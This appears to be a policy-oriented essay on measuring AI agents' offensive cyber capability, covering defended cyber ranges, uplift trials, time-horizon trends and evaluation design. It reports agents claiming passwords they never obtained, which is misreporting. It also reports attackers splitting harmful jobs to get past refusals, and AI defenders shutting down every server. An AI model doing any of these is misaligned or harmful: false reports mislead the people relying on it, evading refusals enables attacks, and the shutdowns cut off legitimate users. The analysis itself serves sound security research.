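In most of the network tests so far, including Zero Energy, nobody was watching for attacks, so the agent lost little except time and tokens when an attempt failed. A defender who responds can make the search harder by changing the target during the search, which makes the attacker's information out of date, or by ending the attack, which makes trial and error risky.

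### The price of a failed attempt

A changing target slows a blind search only modestly. Someone guessing a password from 100 equally likely options needs 50.5 tries on average if they never repeat a guess. If the defender picks a new password at random from the same options after every wrong guess, the average rises only to 100.

Changing the value slows a search far more when the search builds on partial success. With byte-by-byte feedback, finding the four-byte value took about 514 tries. If the value changed after every try, the bytes found so far would be useless, and the search would take about 4.3 billion tries. Most attacks on networks also build on partial success.

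Now suppose the target stays the same but failures can raise an alarm. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the defender notices with probability *d* and removes the attacker for good. Otherwise the attacker is back where they started and tries again. The chance *P* of eventually succeeding therefore satisfies

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

which gives

*P* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

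An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt is certain to succeed eventually if nobody notices the failures. If the defender notices one failure in 20, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed falls to 51%. If the defender notices one in five, it falls to 21%.

For a chain of steps, one multiplies the chances together. With 32 equally hard steps, as in the earlier example, the chance of finishing is:

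| Success per try | Defender notices no failures | 10% of failures | 50% of failures | Every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 45% | 2% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 100% | 85% | 44% | 19% |
| 99% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 72% |

With no defender and unlimited time, all three agents always finish. When the defender notices half of the failures, the best agent finishes about 37 times as often as the worst. Agents can therefore score the same on an undefended range with a large token budget, even if they would perform very differently against a real security team.

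Successful actions can also raise alarms, in which case speed matters as well as accuracy. If a defender had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median on Zero Energy, would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. The fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes, would go unnoticed about 57% of the time. The 10% rate is invented, and real rates surely vary a great deal between companies.

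### The same attacker with and without defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of defenders by running the same attacking agent with and without them. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders were also language-model agents, and used either the same model or a smaller one, alias2-mini.

The first experiments used two small test networks and lasted 60 minutes each. The attacker captured these numbers of flags:

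| Defenders | Network of six machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine did little good, because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same weakness. A single agent that controlled every machine stopped the attacker completely and cost $1.31 to $6.41 per session.

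But these zeros are weak evidence of how well the defenders detect attacks. The undefended attacker needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag, and on the smaller network the defenders had secured every machine well before that. The experiment mostly measured the benefit of fixing a network just before an attack. On the larger network, the defenders also blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This would keep out customers as well as attackers, but the scoring counted only flags.

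Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger exercises from a company that supplies cyber ranges to governments and armed forces. One simulates a business, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Defender | Machines fully compromised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
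| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | 16 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

(The 16 machines include some that weren't on the original list of 15.)

On the company network, the Opus defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed but still lost. It changed the staff passwords without securing the monitoring system, and the attacker got the new passwords from that system's records. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours, but it did little that helped and eventually locked itself out. In the formula, noticing a failure counts towards *d* only if the defender then responds effectively.

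The defenders' apparently complete success at the two organisations comes from an unfair comparison. Without a defender, the attacker had about 48 hours, while the defended runs ended in less than seven, after the attacker had stopped making progress. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit its result mainly to existing security measures, such as strong passwords. The Opus defender contained the attacker within 48 minutes, but some of its success probably also came from the network it was defending.

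Each defended exercise ran only once per defender. The paper's main claim, that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%, also leaves out the single-machine defenders and alias2-mini's failure on the company network. The experiments are good evidence that a defender can make a large difference, but they don't establish how large it usually is.

### Agents that need many tries

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Windows office network with endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. The agents started with access to one machine and had to reach a protected file elsewhere. They worked from an expert's plan, from a plan they wrote themselves, or with only the objective and what they could find out from the network.

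With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine tasks in the easier scenario, while the other two completed three and one. In the harder scenario, the best models completed six of ten. Without help, the agents set their own tasks, so those results aren't directly comparable with the expert-plan results. The best run completed 16 of 20 tasks in the easier scenario and 10 of 20 in the harder one. All these figures come from the best of several runs, so a typical attempt would do worse.

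The scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, because the models tested date from late 2025 and the best unaided run used about 1.25 million tokens, compared with the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. How the agents failed is more informative. In one run, a routine task took nine attempts. If a defender had a 10% chance of noticing each of the eight failures, the agent would complete the task unnoticed only 43% of the time. In another run, the agent failed to obtain a password but carried on as though it had one, and its later logins failed.

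Nobody responded to the agents in this study either. Mamun and colleagues didn't measure how easily a security team would have detected the agents, and the endpoint protection wasn't active throughout the easier scenario. The study shows that ordinary office software and security settings cause many failed attempts, but not how those failures would affect an attacker.

### Attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

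A defender can also learn from previous attacks, and the attacker can learn from the new defences. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this competitive co-evolution. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) cites work on it from 1997, as well as CANDLES, a 2015 system that evolved network attackers and defenders together.

In ordinary evolutionary search a candidate's score is fixed, but in co-evolution it depends on the current opponents, so an attacker that did well earlier may do badly later without having changed. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, using a simulated network with six attacking agents and five defending ones. When only one side evolved, it reached higher scores and kept them for longer. When both evolved, neither side's scores went as high or as low,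 and they kept fluctuating.

One would expect this if an attacker that evolves against a fixed defender scores partly by exploiting that defender's particular behavior. But the experiments used only ten attackers and ten defenders at a time, because every attacker had to face every defender, which meant 100 pairings per generation in a slow simulator.

Defenders trained with reinforcement learning have the same weakness. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 25 specialists for *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. They explain that most simulators train defenders against attackers with a fixed strategy, and warn that such defenders are likely to cope badly with other strategies. They recommend training both sides together where possible. They also want simulators to include ordinary users, because a defender that trains without them may learn to protect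 a network by disrupting everyone's work. The blocked servers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are an example of this problem, although those defenders were language models that hadn't trained on the range.

*Trident* (2026) tested how brittle these defenders are. In the simulator CyberWheel, an attacker directed by a specially trained language model with only 7 billion parameters cut the defenders' reward by more than 99%. In another simulator, it reduced their scores by an average of 628%. Scores can fall by more than 100% only because they can be negative, so this figure doesn't measure how many more machines the attacker took over.

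Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues hope that ranges with defenders will stay difficult as AI improves, because better models will help both sides. They cite an earlier contest between AI attackers and defenders that found no statistically significant difference between the two. But their own experiment with alias2-mini on the company network shows what can happen when the attacker has the better model, as it might against a company that is slow to adopt new ones.

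### Tests on working systems

Researchers built all these networks for testing. A few organisations have also tried AI agents on their own systems, though some of these tests were closer to real attacks than others.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for weaknesses in the institute's cloud research platform. The AI agents worked on a separate copy with the same defences as the original but no real users or data. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this by combining five independent steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

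The researchers hadn't planted this weakness, so the result is better evidence that models can find real weaknesses than success on a capture-the-flag task would be. The result is weaker evidence about detection. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as suspicious. For the same agent, *d* could therefore be zero or considerably higher, depending on which system the owner had installed. AISI doesn't report when the alerts occurred, so we can't tell whether a defender acting on them would have stopped the attack.

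The UK government ran a broader trial in its own departments. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine organisations used frontier models for a month and identified 407 weaknesses. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses were already known, and other safeguards covered some of them. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

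Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that two pilots produced 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government hasn't published how many were serious. The first pilot resembles the searches of open-source software more than an attack on a network, because the models scanned public source code. It shows that agents can find flaws in software people depend on, but the models didn't have to get past any defenders to read the code.

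### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university computer science department's network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in daily use. Each participant started with a student's level of access. The researchers counted up to ten hours of work for each and scored the findings on difficulty and severity.

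Their own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model that gives tasks to other agents, plus a component that checks findings before submission. They tested two versions with different models. The table compares them with the best professional and with two simpler agents:

| Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
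| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. At the time, it cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. Lin and colleagues point out that some versions cost $18 an hour, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh.

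ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, which required using a graphical interface. The professionals were also better at following up a discovery, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

Benchmark scores didn't predict these results very well. On Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Keeping track of a long search over thousands of machines seems to be a separate skill that short tasks hardly measure.

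Although this was a live network, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. This helped the professionals as well as the agents, so it doesn't obviously distort the ranking. But both probably found more vulnerabilities than an uninvited attacker would have in the same ten hours.

### Real intrusions

Real attacks involve defenders who haven't agreed to a test, but the public evidence about these attacks is much poorer. The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while an AI agent did 80–90% of the work. The attackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number. The agent sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so its results needed checking.

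Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested, partly because the company published few technical details that outsiders could check. The agent's share of the work also depends on how one counts it, since choosing a target may take a person a few minutes and still matter more than hours of scanning. Still, if Anthropic's account is broadly right, an agent with some human direction got past the defences of at least a few organisations, using a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

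A more recent case is even less clear. Chapman reports that an attack in late November 2026 affected the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and that officials took systems offline as a precaution. Indications emerged that the attackers may have used AI tools, and the prime minister ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. There is no public account of what any AI tools did, so the case isn't evidence for or against the range results.

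### Which way the missing elements bias range results

Because the ranges have no defenders, their results overestimate how often an agent would succeed against a single, well-watched company. The overestimate is largest for agents that are slow or need many retries, and could be fairly small for an agent that rarely fails and finishes in a few hours. The results are also too high because the agent starts with a foothold, which a real attacker has to get first.

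The lack of users, by contrast, makes the attacker look weaker than it would be in a real company. In a range without employees, such as Zero Energy, the attacker has nobody to trick. An AI defender, if the range has one, can also shut down services without anyone complaining.

The small size of most ranges could bias the results either way, because a larger network takes longer to search but has more weak points. On the university network, the ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, even though the university scans its machines every month.

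Tests that leave out human help underestimate what attackers can do with these models. In the easier scenario of *Autonomous Adversary*, three models completed every task when given an expert's plan, and none did so on its own. Criminals and spies can supply such direction, as the operators in Anthropic's case apparently did.

Ranges also usually measure success against one target, but many attackers can try many targets, so even a low success rate per target can leave them with many victims. If an agent gets into only 2% of companies before defenders throw it out, an attacker who tries 100 similar companies still has about an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98^100). At $168 per attempt, the median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and companies that warn each other would lower the odds. But being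 caught by one company usually doesn't stop an attacker from trying the next.

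## What do the results mean for forecasts of uplift?

An attacker who can make 100 attempts for $16,800 isn't necessarily better off because of AI, since they may already have had cheap tools that do the same job. Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks often run together three quantities that need different kinds of evidence:

- Autonomous capability is what a model can do by itself. Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure it.
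- Uplift is the difference that AI makes to what a person or group achieves. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group without AI.
- Realised harm is damage to real victims that wouldn't have happened without AI. To measure it, someone needs records of attacks and losses from before and after, and some way to tell whether AI made the difference.

In its simplest form,

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI).

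The same benchmark score can mean a lot of uplift for one person and hardly any for another. Suppose an agent completes a certain attack 90% of the time. A novice who could never have managed the attack alone gains up to 90 percentage points in success rate. A professional who already succeeds 85% of the time gains only about 5, although the agent may save them days of work.

### A trial with 157 people

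AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack chains. About half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the others worked without AI.

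On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates weren't statistically significant.

That is weak evidence that AI didn't help. Even if we compare everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as 16 points, and it can be larger for novices alone. We can learn even less about uplift from the harder chains, because the difference in completion rates will be close to zero on any task that nobody can finish.

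Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work at every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and the people who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

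Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions. A patient attacker might avoid refusals by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of eight novice-level attacks to test whether mid-2025 models would help with such requests. The benchmark measures the help models give, but finding out what novices do with that help still requires a trial.

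### The same challenges a few months later

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its results no longer described what a novice could do with the best public tools. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available that April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

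Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That seems right for these challenges, since a person's skill matters little once the agent does all the work. But they inferred this from what the agents did on their own, because no novices took part in the second study. That study also changed both the models and how they were used (as agents instead of chatbots), so we can't tell which change mattered more. Not every run was a fresh start, since in one case an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

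The NeuroGrid hacking contest provides a larger but less controlled comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges over 72 hours, and the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. But teams registered as one type or the other, so stronger or more motivated teams may have been more likely to bring an agent.

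IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. RAND's trial showed hints of the opposite pattern. Both could be true if error-prone agents need experts to correct them. The advantage of expertise would then shrink as agents improve. This is a guess for now, and repeating RAND's trial with agents would be a good way to test it.

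### How fast are time horizons growing?

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so forecasters mostly rely on trends in autonomous capability. To estimate a time horizon, researchers give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − β))),

where θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task (the logarithm of the time it takes a skilled human), and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which β equals θ. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β counts doublings of human time and *a* is 0.7, for example, it is about a quarter as long.

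If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated that *D* was 8 months for its narrow cyber tasks, which means 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means 5.9-fold growth a year. After two years, a one-hour horizon would become eight hours at the slower rate and 34 hours at the faster one.

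AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the first estimate, eight months, as an upper bound on the doubling time, and warns readers not to treat the trends as a forecast. The second estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gives 4.1 to 5.0 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

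Researchers outside government have found similar growth rates. In a self-funded study published on the forum LessWrong, software engineer Peters (2025) ran models from 2019 to mid-2025 on five sets of tasks. The tasks took humans from half a second to 25 hours, and the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a later study by the firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

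| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| Peters, 2019 to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 18-fold |

The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. For the best models of mid-2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes, while AISI found one of more than an hour. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and, on the capture-the-flag tasks, at most 15 or 25 tool calls, which would have cut many attempts short. For the hardest tasks, Peters also used the time taken by the first team to solve each one in a competition. Such teams are faster than a typical expert, which makes the tasks, and therefore the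 models' horizons, look shorter. Other flaws probably pushed Peters's estimate up, since some of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data.

Peters's six minutes in 2025 and the three hours that Lyptus found for the best models of early 2026 should therefore not be treated as points on one trend. Much of the thirtyfold rise between them, in well under a year, would come from the change of test.

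### The trend depends on the token budget

AISI measured its 4.7-month trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable over time. It later refitted the trend at different budgets and found that, for models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

The 60% applies to the number of doublings. Suppose horizons grew fourfold, or two doublings, in a year at the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would give 3.2 doublings, or about ninefold growth.

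The trend gets steeper because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around four hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. Lyptus found a similar effect at smaller budgets. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

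Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 would not give a reliable doubling time for 50 million tokens, though it yields 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth a year. The 4.7 months came from models released between late 2024 and February 2026, while the 60% compares two trends for a different set of models over a different period. The newer trend at 2.5 million tokens may not have a doubling time of 4.7 months.

The higher token limit is usually more relevant for forecasting attacks. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average, which few serious attackers would find too expensive. The lower limit is still useful for comparing old models with new ones.

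### What earlier forecasts got wrong

The sceptics of 2019 to 2021 correctly observed that reinforcement-learning programs struggled with small simulated networks. They were wrong to treat this as evidence about machine learning in general, including systems that start with a lot of knowledge.

Measuring the old trend more carefully probably would not have prevented this mistake. Forecasters could not have predicted language-model agents from steady improvement in small RL programs, because the agents were a different kind of system. A forecast based on today's agents could fail in the same way if another kind of system replaces them.

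People who test the current systems have also underestimated them. After the first tests on Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. AISI had access to the best public and private evidence, so its error suggests that outsiders should put wide margins on their own predictions.

Some forecasts have also been too early. In 2018, researchers warned about automated hacking and other misuses of AI that they thought plausible within five years, but the first publicly known case of an AI agent autonomously attacking well-defended targets came in 2025.

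The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that the recent models broke the trend. It cites a benchmark on which the best models at the start of 2026 scored around 80% and Mythos Preview scored 93%, only slightly above the projected level. Some of the surprise did come from people who hadn't been following the scores. But a score can't rise above 100%, so progress near the top looks smaller than it is. A rise from 80% to 93% cuts the failure rate from 20% to 7%, and if the failure rate at each step of a long attack fell by that much, the attack would be much more likely to succeed.

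### Why the lines may not continue

The trends have become hard to measure. AISI's set of narrow tasks had only six that take a human eight hours or more, and none that take longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, it's impossible to tell from the results how long a task it could handle. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is longer than any task AISI described in May, so it presumably relies on extending the fitted curve.

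Saturation makes a forecast less certain, because the true horizon could be far longer than the estimate, or the models could start to fail on tasks only slightly longer than those in the test. Experts' estimates of human time add more uncertainty, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks.

The trends also come from tests without defenders. If defenders catch a constant share of failed attempts, doubling the time horizon could increase the number of successful intrusions by less than a factor of two. It could also increase the number by much more, because success over a long chain of steps is so sensitive to the failure rate.

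Then there is everything an attacker does besides search. A ransomware group has to choose victims, negotiate with them, collect the money and launder it. Suppose that finding and exploiting weaknesses takes a fraction *f* of the group's time, and AI makes this part *s* times faster. The whole operation then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If *f* is 60% and *s* is 100, the factor is only about 2.5. Even an infinitely fast searcher couldn't raise it above 2.5, because the other 40% of the work would remain. The percentages are invented, and AI may speed up some of the other work as well. But this limit is a good reason to follow Aguirre and colleagues' advice to measure uplift on the tasks that currently hold attackers back.

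The formula doesn't apply to someone who couldn't attack before. If search was the only thing stopping them, AI takes them from no attacks to some. Adding capable attackers may therefore matter more than speeding up existing ones.

### Cheaper attempts, and models anyone can download

The cost of an attack can fall quickly from one model to the next. On the Zero Energy network, Constantin gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop of about 60% between two models that both came out in the second half of 2026. This comparison covers only two models on one network, so it doesn't establish a trend.

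If the cost fell by the same proportion once more, an attempt would cost about $66 instead of $168, and 100 attempts about $6,600 instead of $16,800. This would matter most to attackers with many targets, since a well-funded spy agency would hardly notice the saving per attempt. Cheaper computation helps a fuzzer much less, because each additional bug takes exponentially more work.

Besides cost, another barrier is that the companies that own the best models can refuse requests, monitor use and ban customers. Attackers can avoid these controls once there is a comparable open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best recent open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Lyptus found an average lag of 5.7 months.

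On narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The longer lag on the range could mean that open models are worse at sustaining a long attack, but AISI has only a few ranges and so considers this comparison weaker.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that those of open models are about a third to a half as long as those of frontier models. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

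If the lag stays the same, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. But AISI measured the lag against models from before the April 2026 jump, and warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Developers of open models may need longer to reproduce a sudden improvement than a gradual one.

### From a benchmark score to expected harm

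Some researchers have tried to combine all this into a single estimate of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each for a different type of attack. Each divides the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities. In simplified form,

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

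A moderate change in each factor that determines expected harm can produce a large change in the total, because the factors multiply. If 200 criminals each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 50%, the harm rises about fivefold, to $51 million, since 1.5^4 is about 5.1.

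Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. If AI could raise each factor by 0% to 100%, the answer could range from $10 million to $160 million. The nine models account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its plausible range and records the spread of results.

The plausible ranges come from expert judgement, gathered in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The researchers told the experts how an AI system scored on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how such a system would affect each factor. They also put the questions to language models playing the role of experts.

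The risk models therefore assume much of what we want to find out. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as autonomous ransomware. Experts have to supply the link themselves, and they may be no better at it than the experts who expected Zero Energy to last. The simulated experts could help check for consistency, but they may share blind spots because they learned from similar text. Once the leading systems all score close to 100% on a benchmark, a risk model based on it can no longer distinguish between them.

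The argument for this approach is that decisions about risk need some estimate, and writing the model down at least lets people see where they disagree. Nuclear regulators use expert judgement for the same reason. I would trust such a model to identify the most important factor much more readily than I would trust its total in dollars. Data from uplift trials and incident records could gradually replace the experts' guesses.

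### Harm so far, and the NCSC's position

The capability results might suggest a rise in realised harm, but the record doesn't yet show one. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had seen no comparable increase in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts still hadn't observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

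This may be because criminals are slow to adopt new tools, defenders are fixing the flaws in time, or the best models are too well guarded. Some AI-assisted attacks may also look like ordinary ones, since victims rarely know what software an intruder used. AI companies can see some of the AI use that victims miss. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the attackers' techniques to classify the misuse that Anthropic investigated during one year. But a company can investigate only the misuse it notices, and such cases don't show which attacks would have happened without AI.

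In its annual report of November 2026, the NCSC warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency also called it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028.

Officials there describe the balance between attack and defence slightly differently. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they know at once whether an exploit worked. Defenders have no clear signal like this, and a mistaken change can shut down the system they are protecting. According to the annual report, defenders keep a structural advantage because they control the environment and can change it. These views are compatible if defenders need years of investment to realise their advantage and attackers can use the new models immediately.

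The NCSC set out its latest position on December 1, 2026, after the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But the NCSC thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

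The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027, and says any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It advises organisations to take whatever they can off the public internet and to patch the rest within hours instead of days. This advice holds whichever doubling time is right, because attackers already commonly got in through unpatched systems on the internet.

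## How should a cyber capability evaluation be designed?

AI companies and governments base decisions on test results, so a mistake in a test's design can distort those decisions. AISI repeats a lesson from earlier exercises in its account of an international exercise on testing agents: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two careful tests of the same model can therefore give very different scores, and readers need to know which methodological choices produced each score.

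### Starting from an attacker

According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators usually begin by working out how an AI system could cause harm, then design tasks that stand in for the harmful act. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, why and how.

Different attackers require different tests. A ransomware group can choose among thousands of small companies, so the relevant measure is the cost per success over many ordinary networks. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files would pay for hundreds of attempts, so the best result against one well-guarded network matters more. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

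The threat model should also include what each stage of an attack costs today. If a scanner (a program that checks machines for known weaknesses) already does one stage for $20, an agent that does it perfectly saves the attacker at most $20. If another stage takes a specialist a month, an agent that does half of it could save thousands of dollars. Tests of the expensive stages are therefore more informative about uplift.

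OpenAI's top risk level for cyber capability, "Critical", is an example of a threat model turned into a threshold. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. ExploitBench can't show that a model meets the first condition, because it supplies the bug. Zero Energy is relevant to the second, but people still have to judge what counts as "hardened" and "novel".

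### What the agent learns and where it starts

An agent may do well because the test gives it more feedback than a real target would. ExploitBench, for example, let models check their progress against its automatic tests any number of times. In a milder case, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in live hacking contests, where ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong solutions but corrected them on the first try after seeing the error message. Someone attacking their own copy of a program would also see such messages, but someone attacking a remote server might see only a closed connection. The evaluator should give the agent the same replies that the attacker in the threat model would get. If extra feedback is useful for other reasons, the evaluator can include it in a second version of the test and compare the two scores to see how much it helped.

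The next choice is whether to plant a route to the target. AISI left one out of Zero Energy because a planted route guarantees that persistence can succeed. But if an agent fails on a network without a planted route, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was too weak or the network had no way in. An evaluator can partly solve this by running the agent on a similar network with a known route, or by asking human experts to attack the original network.

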